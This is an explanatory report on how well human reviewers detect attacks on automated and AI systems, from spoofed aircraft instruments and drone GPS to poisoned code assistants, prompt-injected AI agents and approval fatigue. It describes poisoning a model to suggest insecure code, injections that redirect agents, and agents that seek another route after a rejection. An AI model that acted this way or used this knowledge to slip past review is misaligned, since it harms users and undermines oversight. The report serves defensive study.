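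People can make more mistakes if they abandon a useful AI system. In the study of fake hotel reviews, they would make 14 more mistakes in every 100 reviews without the AI. Even for the bird images, where people were better than the AI, they would make nine more in every 100 without it. People may abandon a system by switching it off, as some pilots have done with safety systems, or by leaving it running and ignoring its advice.

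Partial distrust also hurts performance. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, people who had seen the five confident errors earned about 4.0 cents per answer after the AI returned to normal, compared with 5.2 cents in the group that hadn't seen them. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports a similar pattern. When following the AI had made people's answers worse, they trusted it less on the next task, and this loss of trust was associated with larger errors.

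Some people overrule good AI systems even without an attack. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites studies of baggage screening and face matching in which people with AI help did worse than the AI alone. It suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute something and underestimate how accurate the AI is. But not everyone resists AI advice. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. An attacker who wants people to abandon an AI may therefore find some groups of users much easier to influence than others.

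The right amount of distrust depends on whether the attack is still going on. Suppose an AI is normally right 95% of the time but only 50% of the time during an attack, and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time. If the reviewer has to choose between following the AI and ignoring it, and p is the probability that the attack is continuing, the two choices are equally good when:

0.95(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.8

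This gives a threshold of p = 1/3, above which the reviewer should ignore the AI and below which they should follow it. A count of past errors is a poor guide to the probability p, because five errors look the same in the record whether the attack that caused them has been stopped or is still under way.

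## Whether operators respond in time and recognise an attack

A supervisor who notices that an automated system is wrong may still act too late to prevent harm. They may also prevent the harm without realising that someone caused the error deliberately, which leaves the attacker free to try again. Researchers have studied these problems mostly with pilots, drone operators and industrial plant staff, who can respond to a wrong output themselves.

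Most of the systems in this research are conventional automation, not AI. An aircraft's collision warning system, for instance, follows fixed rules rather than learning from data. Operators face much the same problem with both, because they have to decide, often quickly and from incomplete evidence, whether to believe a system that is nearly always right.

Operators' success rates are less likely to carry over to AI. Pilots have years of training, written procedures for many faults, backup instruments and usually a co-pilot, while the user of an AI assistant may have none of these. Conventional systems also tend to fail rarely and in familiar ways, so odd behaviour stands out. People who are used to strange answers from a language model have less reason to suspect an attacker when they see another.

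### Three attacks on airline pilots

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) attacked three safety systems while 30 airline pilots flew a simulator. All the pilots were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been until they moved to larger Airbus aircraft. Each flew alone, using a commercial flight simulator on gaming computers. After a practice flight, they made three flights of about half an hour, with a different attack on each. They knew the study was about cyber attacks on aircraft, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

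One attack set off a false terrain alarm. The ground proximity warning system measures an aircraft's height with radio pulses, and an attacker could send false pulses that make the ground seem to approach too fast. In the simulator, the alarm "Terrain, terrain, pull up" sounded about 500 feet above the ground, just before an otherwise normal landing. Twenty of the 30 pilots gave up the landing and climbed away (a go-around). The other ten landed. Seven of these had decided the alarm was false, and five said the good weather had made them comfortable ignoring it.

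Of the 20 remaining pilots, 11 had switched the system off by the second approach. The alarm sounded again for the other nine. Eight landed anyway, and one went around again, then switched the system off before a third approach. The attack delayed most of the pilots once and only one of them twice, but it also left 12 aircraft without a working terrain alarm. That mattered little over flat ground in clear weather, but it could matter a great deal in the mountains.

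Going around after a terrain alarm is reasonable even if the alarm proves false, because a go-around uses some fuel and time, while ignoring a true alarm can kill everyone on board. Pilots therefore train to climb first and investigate afterwards. Three pilots who had landed said they would have gone around in a real aircraft. An attacker who only wants to cause delays can exploit this caution.

Another attack faked the presence of nearby aircraft. The collision avoidance system exchanges radio messages with aircraft in the area and first alerts the pilot to traffic. If one comes closer, the system issues an instruction to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed, which the pilot must follow within seconds. The researchers tried to trigger ten alerts on each flight.

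All but one of the pilots followed these instructions while the system was in its full alert mode. After 4.5 instructions on average, twenty-six reduced the alert level so that they would still hear about nearby traffic but no longer receive instructions. Eleven of the 26 eventually switched the system off completely. Six pilots made extra manoeuvres to avoid the false traffic, and two returned to the airport they had come from.

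Most of the pilots worked out that the other aircraft were not real. They noticed that the intruders moved strangely, that air traffic control could not see them, or that the alerts came far too often. Some said they normally receive at most one such instruction a year. However, the simulated intruders did not fly very realistically, which may have made them easier to recognise.

Pilots who recognised the alerts as false still had to decide whether to ignore them. Three of the four who stayed in full alert mode also thought the system was wrong, but considered it too risky to ignore because the next alert could be about a real aircraft. The pilots who turned the alerts down accepted that risk in exchange for fewer distractions. Twenty-eight of the 30 felt the attack had made the flight less safe.

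The third attack triggered no alarm. It faked the glideslope, the part of the instrument landing system that guides an aircraft down to the start of the runway at a steady angle by radio signal. The false signal led to a point about two kilometres further along, which put the aircraft 352 feet too high. All 30 pilots noticed that something was wrong. Four corrected their path and landed, while the other 26 abandoned the approach at an average height of about 930 feet.

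An aircraft descending from 930 feet at a normal rate of 700 feet per minute touches down in about 80 seconds. That is enough time for a go-around, but the pilots had followed the false signal for most of the approach. Many said everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights beside the runway, which turn all white when an aircraft is too high. In thick fog, they would have seen the lights much later, if at all. Some pilots pointed out that a false signal leading short of the runway would be more dangerous than one leading too far along it.

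After the go-around, nine pilots chose to land using satellite navigation, eight kept using the part of the landing system that guides an aircraft sideways, six flew by eye, and three used other radio or radar guidance. These methods worked because the researchers had attacked only one system. An attacker who expected pilots to switch to satellite navigation could try to spoof that too, but this would cost more and carry a higher risk of discovery.

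Smith and colleagues did not include ordinary faults for comparison, so their results cannot show whether pilots handle attacks better or worse than they handle equipment failures. The pilots were also probably more suspicious than usual, since they had all come to take part in a study of cyber attacks. On the other hand, they flew without a second pilot, who would have helped with the workload, and most said that this and the simulator's controls had limited them at least somewhat.

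Smith and colleagues also describe an earlier simulator study of six kinds of attack on navigation and flight-management systems. Pilots noticed most of the attacks. Whether pilots notice an attack may depend on what else they can check. For example, a false landing path conflicts with the heights printed on the approach chart, but a false message about cargo distribution may look like a routine update.

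### Pilots who did not expect an attack

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) analysed the decisions of 21 pilots who thought they were taking part in a study of cockpit design. The pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching a radio beacon. The beacon's needle normally swings round when an aircraft passes overhead, but for ten of the pilots the researchers made it swing round eight miles before the beacon. A pilot who believed the needle might turn too early.

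Every pilot flew this approach once without a warning and once with one. In the warning, air traffic control said that the aircraft might be under a cyber attack that had compromised its systems, and that the pilot could no longer use the radio. The warning was false for eleven pilots, who were never under attack.

| | Pilots under attack who turned correctly | Pilots not under attack who turned correctly |
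|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 4 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| With a warning | 7 of 10 | 8 of 11 |

The attack clearly caused errors, even though the pilots who faced it were more experienced, averaging about 6,000 flying hours compared with about 950 in the other group. The researchers deliberately chose a problem that they expected about half of the pilots to fail, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how pilots would cope with other attacks.

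The effects of the warning were not statistically significant, but they are plausible. The warning gave pilots under attack an explanation for the strange needle, but it made pilots with working instruments begin to doubt them. If we take the numbers at face value, the warning led to three more correct decisions in ten when it was true and three fewer in eleven when it was false. Warnings like this one would therefore have to be true about half the time to do more good than harm. A more specific warning might do better, because this one did not identify which system to distrust and the pilots had nobody to ask.

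Gontar and colleagues also tracked where the pilots looked during the 25 seconds after the attack began, or would have begun. With neither an attack nor a warning, pilots spent 60% of their looking time on basic flying instruments, such as those for speed and altitude. This share fell to 35% during an attack without a warning, because pilots spent more time looking at the navigation displays. A false warning had a similar effect, reducing the share to 39%.

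The pilots' ratings of their workload show the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 24 with neither an attack nor a warning, 37 with a false warning, 42 with an attack and a warning, and 49 with an attack alone. Working out what is wrong takes attention away from flying, so an attack on one instrument could lead a pilot to miss an unrelated problem.

The experiment compared an attack with normal operation but not with an ordinary beacon failure. If a failure made the needle swing in exactly the same way, an unwarned pilot could not tell the two apart from the cockpit, so the pilot's first response to both should be the same.

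A more recent study, *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), tested less experienced pilots. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated light aircraft in three scenarios. In the first, false navigation data could lead the student to the wrong airport. In the second, the instruments showed a false speed and a heading towards the wrong one of two parallel runways, and the weather was too poor for the student to check by looking outside. In the third, the displayed airspeed fell to zero shortly after take-off.

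The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond to the false data. Beginners took about 52 seconds, students with a private licence 47, and those with a commercial licence or an instructor's rating 42. More experienced students also handled the scenarios better and were more likely to radio for help when unsure. Some students flew a dangerously low approach or slowed down so much that they risked a stall.

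All 30 students seem to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed. More experienced students responded faster but did not always make the right diagnosis. Durieux and colleagues attribute this to a general lack of knowledge about GPS spoofing. They also observed that students at every level tended to look for evidence that fitted their first guess. They acknowledge that this last observation is exploratory, because a single analyst judged it without a validated measure.

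The students' diagnosis may have been reasonable. A light aircraft normally measures airspeed from air pressure, not GPS, so a pilot whose airspeed indicator suddenly drops to zero has good reason to suspect the instrument. The last scenario is closer to an attack on the instrument than to GPS spoofing.

Other features of the simulation could have made the attacks easier or harder to spot. The researchers could not falsify the moving map, so the students could compare it with the false data on the other display. In a real GPS spoofing attack, the map would probably show the false position too. But the students had no automatic alarms, and no air traffic controller to tell them they were off course.

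### Comparing a drone's camera with the map

If an attacker spoofs a drone's GPS, the map on the remote operator's screen shows a false position, but the drone's camera still shows the ground beneath its true position. Researchers at Duke University built a test platform to find out how well people can detect an attack by comparing the map with the camera view.

In Elfar, Zhu and colleagues' *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (2019), 36 people supervised several simulated drones and were occasionally asked to check whether a drone was where the map showed it. They made 641 such checks. Most often they compared the pattern of the roads, and were wrong 15.0% of the time, compared with 20.4% when they compared the terrain and 19.3% when they looked for landmarks. Weighted by how often people used each method, the error rate was about 17%.

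The error rates combine missed attacks with false alarms, so d′ cannot be calculated from them. If people made both kinds of mistake 17% of the time, d′ would be about 1.9, higher than in most of the tests of altered images, but the two rates may have been quite different.

False alarms and missed attacks can both cause losses. In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018) report that operators detected attacks with a success rate of more than 80% in 65% of the sessions, but 17% of the participants lost at least one drone because they misjudged a possible attack. The researchers describe this as "only" 17%, but an organisation with expensive drones may consider it too high.

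In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) found that operators used two dominant strategies, with no significant difference in how often they led to correct detections. Organisations may therefore not have to make every operator follow the same routine, although the study may have been too small to find a modest difference.

The method works because the camera is independent of GPS, meaning that an attacker who controls the GPS signal does not automatically control the video. The drone calculates its estimated arrival time from its GPS position, so that estimate will agree with the map even when the map is wrong, and an operator who checks one against the other will only become more confident. To fool an operator who uses the camera, the attacker would also have to falsify the video or lead the drone to a place that looks much like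 the one on the map.

The same test applies to AI systems. A radiologist who asks an AI to explain its finding gets a second answer based on the same possibly altered scan. A new scan from another machine is better evidence, unless the attacker has compromised that machine too.

Even an independent source helps little when the true and false positions look alike, as two fields often do. A motorway junction is hard to mistake for another place. Elfar and colleagues therefore developed a method that plans the drone's route and chooses when to ask the operator for a check. It uses features such as roads and buildings to predict how likely people are to judge a location correctly, and it limits the number of requests to avoid overloading operators.

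The researchers also asked people to decide which of two images was less likely to be confused with a third. Participants with very little time mostly picked the image in the upper right, and later said they had not had time to look at the lower one. Participants with more time compared both images and tended to choose locations from the routes that the method rated as safer. People under time pressure may therefore not look at evidence that would help them.

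### Seconds to act

An operator can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm is unavoidable

Training affects how long operators take to respond, while the attacker has a good deal of control over how much time they have. In Smith and colleagues' study, the terrain alarm sounded at about 500 feet, and the pilots who went around began to climb at 404 feet on average, a delay of about eight seconds at the normal rate of descent. The alarm meant they didn't have to notice the problem themselves, and years of practice had settled what to do. The student pilots, who had no alarm and no practised response, took about 47 seconds.

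Drivers usually have much less time. Lane-keeping software often uses AI to read road markings from a camera image, so an attacker may be able to mislead it with false markings. The driver has excellent independent evidence through the windscreen. But suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, it has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. When an attack turns it one degree off course, its sideways speed is:

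30 × sin 1° ≈ 0.52 metres per second

The car then crosses the lane marking after about 1.7 seconds. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice the problem, take hold of the wheel and steer back, the car will already be about 40 centimetres into the next lane. A driver with both hands on the wheel might react fast enough, but one who is looking at a phone almost certainly would not. These numbers are assumed, not measured, but they illustrate how little time a driver has to correct even a small steering error.

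Experiments on how quickly drivers take back control of an automated car usually begin with an alarm, so they don't measure how long a driver takes to notice an error without one. They may therefore make human supervision look faster than it would be in an attack that triggers no warning.

The attacker could also make the car drift more slowly. At 0.1 metres per second, it would take nine seconds to reach the lane marking, which is long enough for an attentive driver to correct it easily. But a slow drift is harder to notice, especially on a road where cars wander slightly anyway. Similarly, false positions fed to a drone's navigation system can avoid setting off automatic detectors if they change in small steps. An attacker therefore has to choose between a fast attack, which gives people little time to respond, and a slow one, which they may not notice until late.

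People can respond in time more often if they know an action that is safe whatever the cause of the problem. A pilot who hears a terrain alarm can climb first and then spend several minutes working out whether it was real. Many supervisors of AI systems can also gain time this way. A bank employee who doubts an AI's approval of a large payment can hold the payment until the next day, though someone in a hurry may not think of it. A driver in dense traffic has no equally simple response, because sudden braking can itself cause an accident.

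### When sabotage looks like a fault

The pilots in Smith and colleagues' study mostly treated the attacks as faults, and landed safely, so pilots can cope with an attack without recognising it. If several crews report a faulty glideslope, air traffic control will probably tell other aircraft not to use it, which stops the attack from working even if everyone blames the equipment. But the attacker still has the transmitter and can take it to another airport.

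Unlike a fault, an attacker can also respond to what the operator does. Replacing a failed pump normally solves the problem, but if somebody is switching the pump off remotely, they can switch off the new one as well. An organisation that keeps repairing equipment that isn't broken loses time it could use to look for the attacker.

This happened in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, where a new computer system controlled the sewage pumps by radio. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the attacker had supervised the system's installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. The council then turned him down for a job. From late January 2000, he drove around the area and used a laptop, a two-way radio and a stolen control unit to send false commands to the pumping stations.

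The council's staff soon saw that something was wrong. Pumps stopped responding, stations lost contact with the central computer, and false alarms appeared while real ones failed to. The council suspected faults in the new system and asked the contractor to reinstall and check it. This was reasonable, since new systems often have faults, but it did not help. The system kept no logs, so the engineers had little way to trace the commands.

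In early February, the engineers installed a program that recorded the radio traffic. On 16 March, after nearly two months of unexplained problems, they confirmed that a person was causing them, though they did not yet know who. By then, the central computer could no longer control the pumps properly, and the council sent workers to operate them by hand. On 26 March, about 800,000 litres of untreated sewage overflowed into an open drain in a residential area and a tidal canal. Police caught the man with the equipment in his car on 23 April, 38 days after the engineers had recognised the attack.

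Recognising the attack ten days before the spill was not enough to prevent it, because the engineers could not yet shut the attacker out. The calculation near the start of the report, in which recognising the first attempt greatly reduced the attacker's chance of success, assumed that someone could stop the attacker at once. In Maroochy, stopping the attacker took more than five weeks, and the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

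Idaho National Laboratory lists signs that staff could have noticed earlier, including the missing equipment and the man's car near the pumping stations. Neither sign was part of the control system, so an operator at a screen would not have seen them. To recognise the attack, someone would have had to connect the missing equipment and the parked car with a faulty pump.

Operators are usually being reasonable when they suspect a fault first, because faults are much more common than attacks. If one in 1,000 unexplained problems at a plant is an attack, and an operator sees a symptom that is 20 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, the probability of an attack is about 2% (odds of 20 to 999). If the operator then sees two more independent symptoms, each also 20 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, the probability rises to about 89% (odds of 8,000 to 999).

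Real symptoms are rarely independent, since one broken radio can cause dozens of alarms, so the true probability would rise more slowly. But the example shows why keeping records helps. Each problem in Maroochy could have been a fault when considered on its own. An operator who repairs each one and forgets it will never raise their estimate above the initial 2%.

An attacker can also keep symptoms from reaching the operator. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It could replay earlier, normal readings to the plant's monitoring system while the machines were running abnormally. An operator who relied on those readings had no evidence of an attack or a fault. The operator could learn of the problem only from something outside the monitoring system, such as the sound of a machine or the number of broken centrifuges.

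Even when the readings are genuine, they may not show who or what caused a problem. In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) describe a test water distribution system in which a leak caused by an attacker and one resembling an ordinary fault produced pressure readings that looked alike to a statistical detector. They also interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and engineers from steel and water plants. Eighteen had no measures for telling attacks from faults and knew of no method that was close to reliable.

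The interviews did not test how well anyone could tell an attack from a fault, but they show why the difference matters to a plant. Staff usually deal with a suspected fault by repairing or replacing a part while production continues, whereas a suspected attack can lead them to shut the plant down for hours. Shutting down for a fault loses production needlessly, but the attacker stays in the system if staff treat an attack as a fault. Ahmed and colleagues add that an attacker could hide among the small problems that maintenance teams routinely handle.

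One suggestion is to look at the computer network as well as the machinery. If somebody intercepts a sensor's messages and replaces them with false ones, the false reading may look just like a fault, but the network traffic may contain traces of the interception. The engineers in Maroochy made progress in much this way once they started recording radio messages. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a record of where a document came from and who changed it, which can reveal tampering even when the AI's wrong answer looks like an ordinary error.

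More recent surveys suggest that many plants are still poorly prepared to combine such evidence. For *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 52 security professionals who work with industrial control systems. They point out that a slight change in a sensor reading may come from an attack, a failing part or normal variation. In one of their two surveys, 60% of the 20 participants considered human analysts better than automated systems at detecting anomalies, and 95% wanted people to remain involved in detecting intrusions.

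These are opinions rather than test results, and professionals whose job is to look for intrusions may overrate how well people detect them. The same professionals also said that many components keep inadequate security logs and that analysts receive so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. Asiri and colleagues also found communication gaps between security teams and manufacturing teams. An operator may know that a valve has moved for no reason, while a security analyst knows that an unfamiliar computer has connected to the network. If they do not talk to each other, the operator will probably call for a repair and the analyst may dismiss the connection as a false alarm.

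## Reviewing code suggestions and approving the actions of AI agents

Many people who work with AI review its work one step at a time. A software developer reads the code that an AI assistant suggests and decides whether to keep it. The user of an AI agent often has to approve a command, an email or a payment before the agent goes ahead. Unlike a driver, these reviewers usually have more than a few seconds to act, and they can stop an error before it does any harm. But if an attacker has poisoned the assistant's training data or redirected the agent through prompt injection, the reviewer sees only the resulting suggestion or request, and may have little evidence for judging it.

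### What an approval request leaves out

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The agent requests permission to send £4,200 to an account, and it will do exactly that if the user agrees. But the user can't judge the request without knowing whether the account number came from the company's records or from the email, which a criminal may have written. The user also needs to know what the action will change and whether it can be undone, because the bank may be unable to recall the money.

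Requests from coding agents can be even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, someone who approves a command to run a setup script also approves everything in it. In 80 reports, users let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Such reports can't show how often review fails, because people seldom report the errors they stopped.

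*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should show whether the user can reverse the action. This would help, but the user would still not know what prompted the action. Rejecting a request may not end the problem, because agents typically look for another way to do the task. A user who rejects one harmful request may then have to recognise another that looks different.

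The agent's final report may not reveal the attack either, as *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) confirmed.

### Professional developers with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) asked 30 professional developers to write three short programs. One program had to encrypt social security numbers, another to look up students in a database, and the third to find a website's internet address. Ten developers had a code generator, which produced a block of code from a description in English. Ten had a code completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed. The other ten had no AI tool and mostly searched the web for examples.

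The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools so that it suggested insecure code for these tasks. The suggested code worked but had well-known weaknesses, such as an encryption key written into the program, where anyone who obtained the code could read it. The researchers did not tell the developers about the poisoning or the purpose of the study, though the instructions asked for secure storage. The table shows how many developers in each group left each weakness in their finished code.

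| Weakness in the finished code | Poisoned code generator | Poisoned code completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query open to attack | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| System command open to attack | 70% | 50% | 20% |

One developer without an AI tool failed the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine people. Poisoned suggestions led to 33 of the 34 weaknesses left by developers with the generator and 13 of the 24 left by those with the completion tool. Most developers with the completion tool looked for code on the web first, so the poisoned tool had less influence on what they wrote.

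Most of the developers who had the generator checked its code, but only to see whether it worked. They skimmed the logic, ran the program and submitted it if the output was as expected. Poisoned code passes this test because the weakness does no harm until somebody exploits it.

Eight of the developers with an AI tool worked in cybersecurity, and none of them produced a secure encryption key. Most of the security experts said they knew about the security problems in the tasks but had focused on getting the programs to work in the time available. One tried to generate a random key, ran into errors and accepted the fixed key the tool suggested. That developer had evidently seen the weakness but found it too much trouble to fix.

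The results without an AI tool help explain why developers missed so much. Nine out of ten wrote an insecure database query on their own, so most would probably have seen nothing wrong with a poisoned one. Eight out of ten wrote a safe system command, but only because they left an option at its safe default without thinking about the danger. An assistant that changes this setting removes the protection without contradicting anything the developer knows.

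Oh and colleagues had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so their study can't show how many of the weaknesses the attack caused. Ordinary assistants suggest insecure code too. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. The developers in their study also received only $12 for tasks unrelated to their own work, so they had little reason to worry about security.

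More recent evidence on how people review an agent's code concerns ordinary errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some never ran a check that could have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it, much like the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. Code that works but is insecure also has a silent defect, so reviewers could easily miss poisoned code in the same ways.

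### Whether users notice that an agent has been redirected

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people three tasks each from a set of nine, such as choosing a job applicant, answering emails or planning a trip. An attack had compromised the AI agent in every task. Five of the nine attacks used prompt injection, and the others tampered with the agent's memory or tools. After finishing all three tasks, participants answered neutral questions about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

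Everyone received some form of warning. With a single notice at the start, which only 24% of people noticed, the detection rate for attacks was 8.6%, and only 2.7% of people could correctly describe the attack. The detection rate was 20% with a reminder beside every response, and still only 25% with an alert that interrupted the user when the agent's output was suspicious.

Li and colleagues present these figures as percentages of participants, but they also count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. The lower figures are therefore probably percentages of tasks. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, which makes it hard to tell how precise the comparison between warnings is. Every task contained an attack, so there is no false alarm rate from which to calculate d′. Some of the people who answered "unsure" may have had no particular suspicion.

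The alert helped most when users could easily check the agent's work. Compared with the single notice, it raised the detection rate from 6.3% to 40% for writing a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for planning a trip and from 9.3% to 15% for answering emails. The figures for the alert apparently come from about 20 people per task, but it is plausible that a warning is of limited use to people who can't find out what is wrong.

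People with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than other users. Among those who saw only the single notice, experts noticed 6.8% of attacks and other users 9.6%. Li and colleagues think that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and take the process behind it for granted. This may be true, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Knowing that a task was risky did not help much either. Participants rated the medical task the most dangerous of the nine, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

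The reminders and alerts also often increased trust in the agent among people who noticed no attack, and some said the warnings had made them feel safer. In an earlier study, *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), people who had watched agents under attack remained as willing to delegate tasks to them as before. The researchers suggest that participants may not have realised they were watching attacks.

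Neither study reports a comparison with ordinary agent errors. Yan (2026) tested ordinary errors, with no attacker involved, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated agent as it took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or rejected each action individually let through about 40% of the actions that overreached and approved most of the actions that the task required.

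People stopped about 60% of the ordinary errors in Yan's study but noticed at most 25% of the attacks in Li and colleagues' study. This difference doesn't show that induced errors are harder to catch, because Yan's participants judged each action before it happened, while Li and colleagues' participants answered general questions after the work was over. Yan adapted the task from a security test in which an attacker causes the additional actions through prompt injection. If the agent asked permission for the same action, the user would have the same reasons to refuse whether or not an attacker had caused it.

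Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance, such as never letting the agent delete anything. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to have the agent ask each time. Being asked each time did not make them more careful, and they let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, mostly by approving them personally.

Human reviewers did much better in *VerificAgent* (2025), which describes 60 attempts to plant harmful rules in an agent's memory. Automated filters let 13 through, and human reviewers removed all 13 in a routine check. The reviewers could read the rules directly, and one told the agent never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. Most people would question that rule, but they might not question a request to delete one particular file. The sample is also small, and reviewers who miss one harmful rule in ten would still catch all 13 about a quarter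 of the time.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of the coding agent Claude Code stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Suppose five of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user rejects all five, along with 25 harmless requests for other reasons. A careless user approves all five and rejects 30 harmless requests. Both approved 97% of the requests, but only the careful user stopped the attacks. To tell these users apart, we need to know what share of the harmful requests each approved.

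Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be right, but people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic measured how often people approve harmful requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, and the rest approved it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

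The experiment does not give the testers' false alarm rate. If they rejected 3% of the harmless requests, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject requests in general, their d′ would be about 0.8. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people. The drop is still consistent with repetition making people less attentive.

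Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run this comparison, since it used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their review to the automated check would have made little difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

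Independent surveys also suggest that approval becomes a habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their AI-generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who worried about the risks did not report approving actions more carefully. These results are self-reported, and some developers may have had other safeguards that made close review less necessary.

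In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar requests when they were tired or short of time. So someone who approves the same kind of request every day may just want to get on with their work, and may not trust the agent any more than before.

Better models could reduce the number of harmful requests that users see. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, prompt injection succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against its latest models, even without the automated check. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, and attackers who adapt to the new ones may succeed more often. A lower success rate is good for users, but the low-prevalence effect could make them more likely to miss the rare attack that gets through.

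### Human approval in official guidance

Government agencies recommend human approval mainly for actions with serious consequences. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a co-author, released it on 1 May. The guidance advises organisations to require human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records.

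Under the guidance, system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. This matters for prompt injection because an agent that could decide for itself might follow a hidden instruction not to ask. Organisations should also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, under the same guidance, which could preserve evidence of an attack.

If agents ask for approval only of important actions, users should get fewer requests and perhaps tire less. None of the experiments above tested whether people who see fewer requests catch more of the harmful ones. The user approving the £4,200 payment would still need to know where the account number came from, even if it were the only request that day.

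The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that a compromised agent's logs can look legitimate because the agent acts under a trusted identity. They therefore advise against relying on any single security mechanism, and recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. They don't estimate how many harmful requests a human reviewer will stop.

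The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* lists human approval of high-risk actions, such as sending emails outside the organisation, as a control against prompt injection. It also advises organisations to train staff to treat AI outputs as untrusted.

The December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, puts more emphasis on technical limits. David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argues that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The article recommends designing systems so that a successful attack can do little damage, and its main steps do not include human approval.

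One of its suggestions is that an agent reading material from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. In the invoice example, the agent could read the email but could not make a payment while doing so, even one the user had approved.

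## How much protection human review gives and what improves it

An attack on an AI system causes harm only if it fools the AI and nobody stops the result. The chance of harm is therefore the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(attack fools the AI) × P(nobody reviews the case, or the reviewer accepts the output, given that the attack fooled the AI)

Suppose an attack fools the AI 40% of the time, and a person reviews half of the cases and stops 80% of the wrong outputs they see. They stop 40% of all the wrong outputs, so 60% get through, and the chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. Stopping 90% of the wrong outputs they see would lower this only to 22%, while reviewing every case and still stopping 80% would lower it to 8%.

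This assumes that the attacker can't influence which cases go to the reviewer. If confident answers skip review and the attacker can make the AI confident, the second probability is 1 and the chance of harm is 40%, however good the reviewer is.

### Why success with ordinary errors is a poor guide

The second probability in the formula covers only attacks that have already fooled the AI. An organisation may know how often its reviewers catch the AI's ordinary errors, but that rate may not apply here, because induced errors may be easier or harder to notice. Nguyen and colleagues' participants rejected more induced errors than ordinary ones, while the radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' study noticed almost nothing wrong with altered CT scans until someone warned them.

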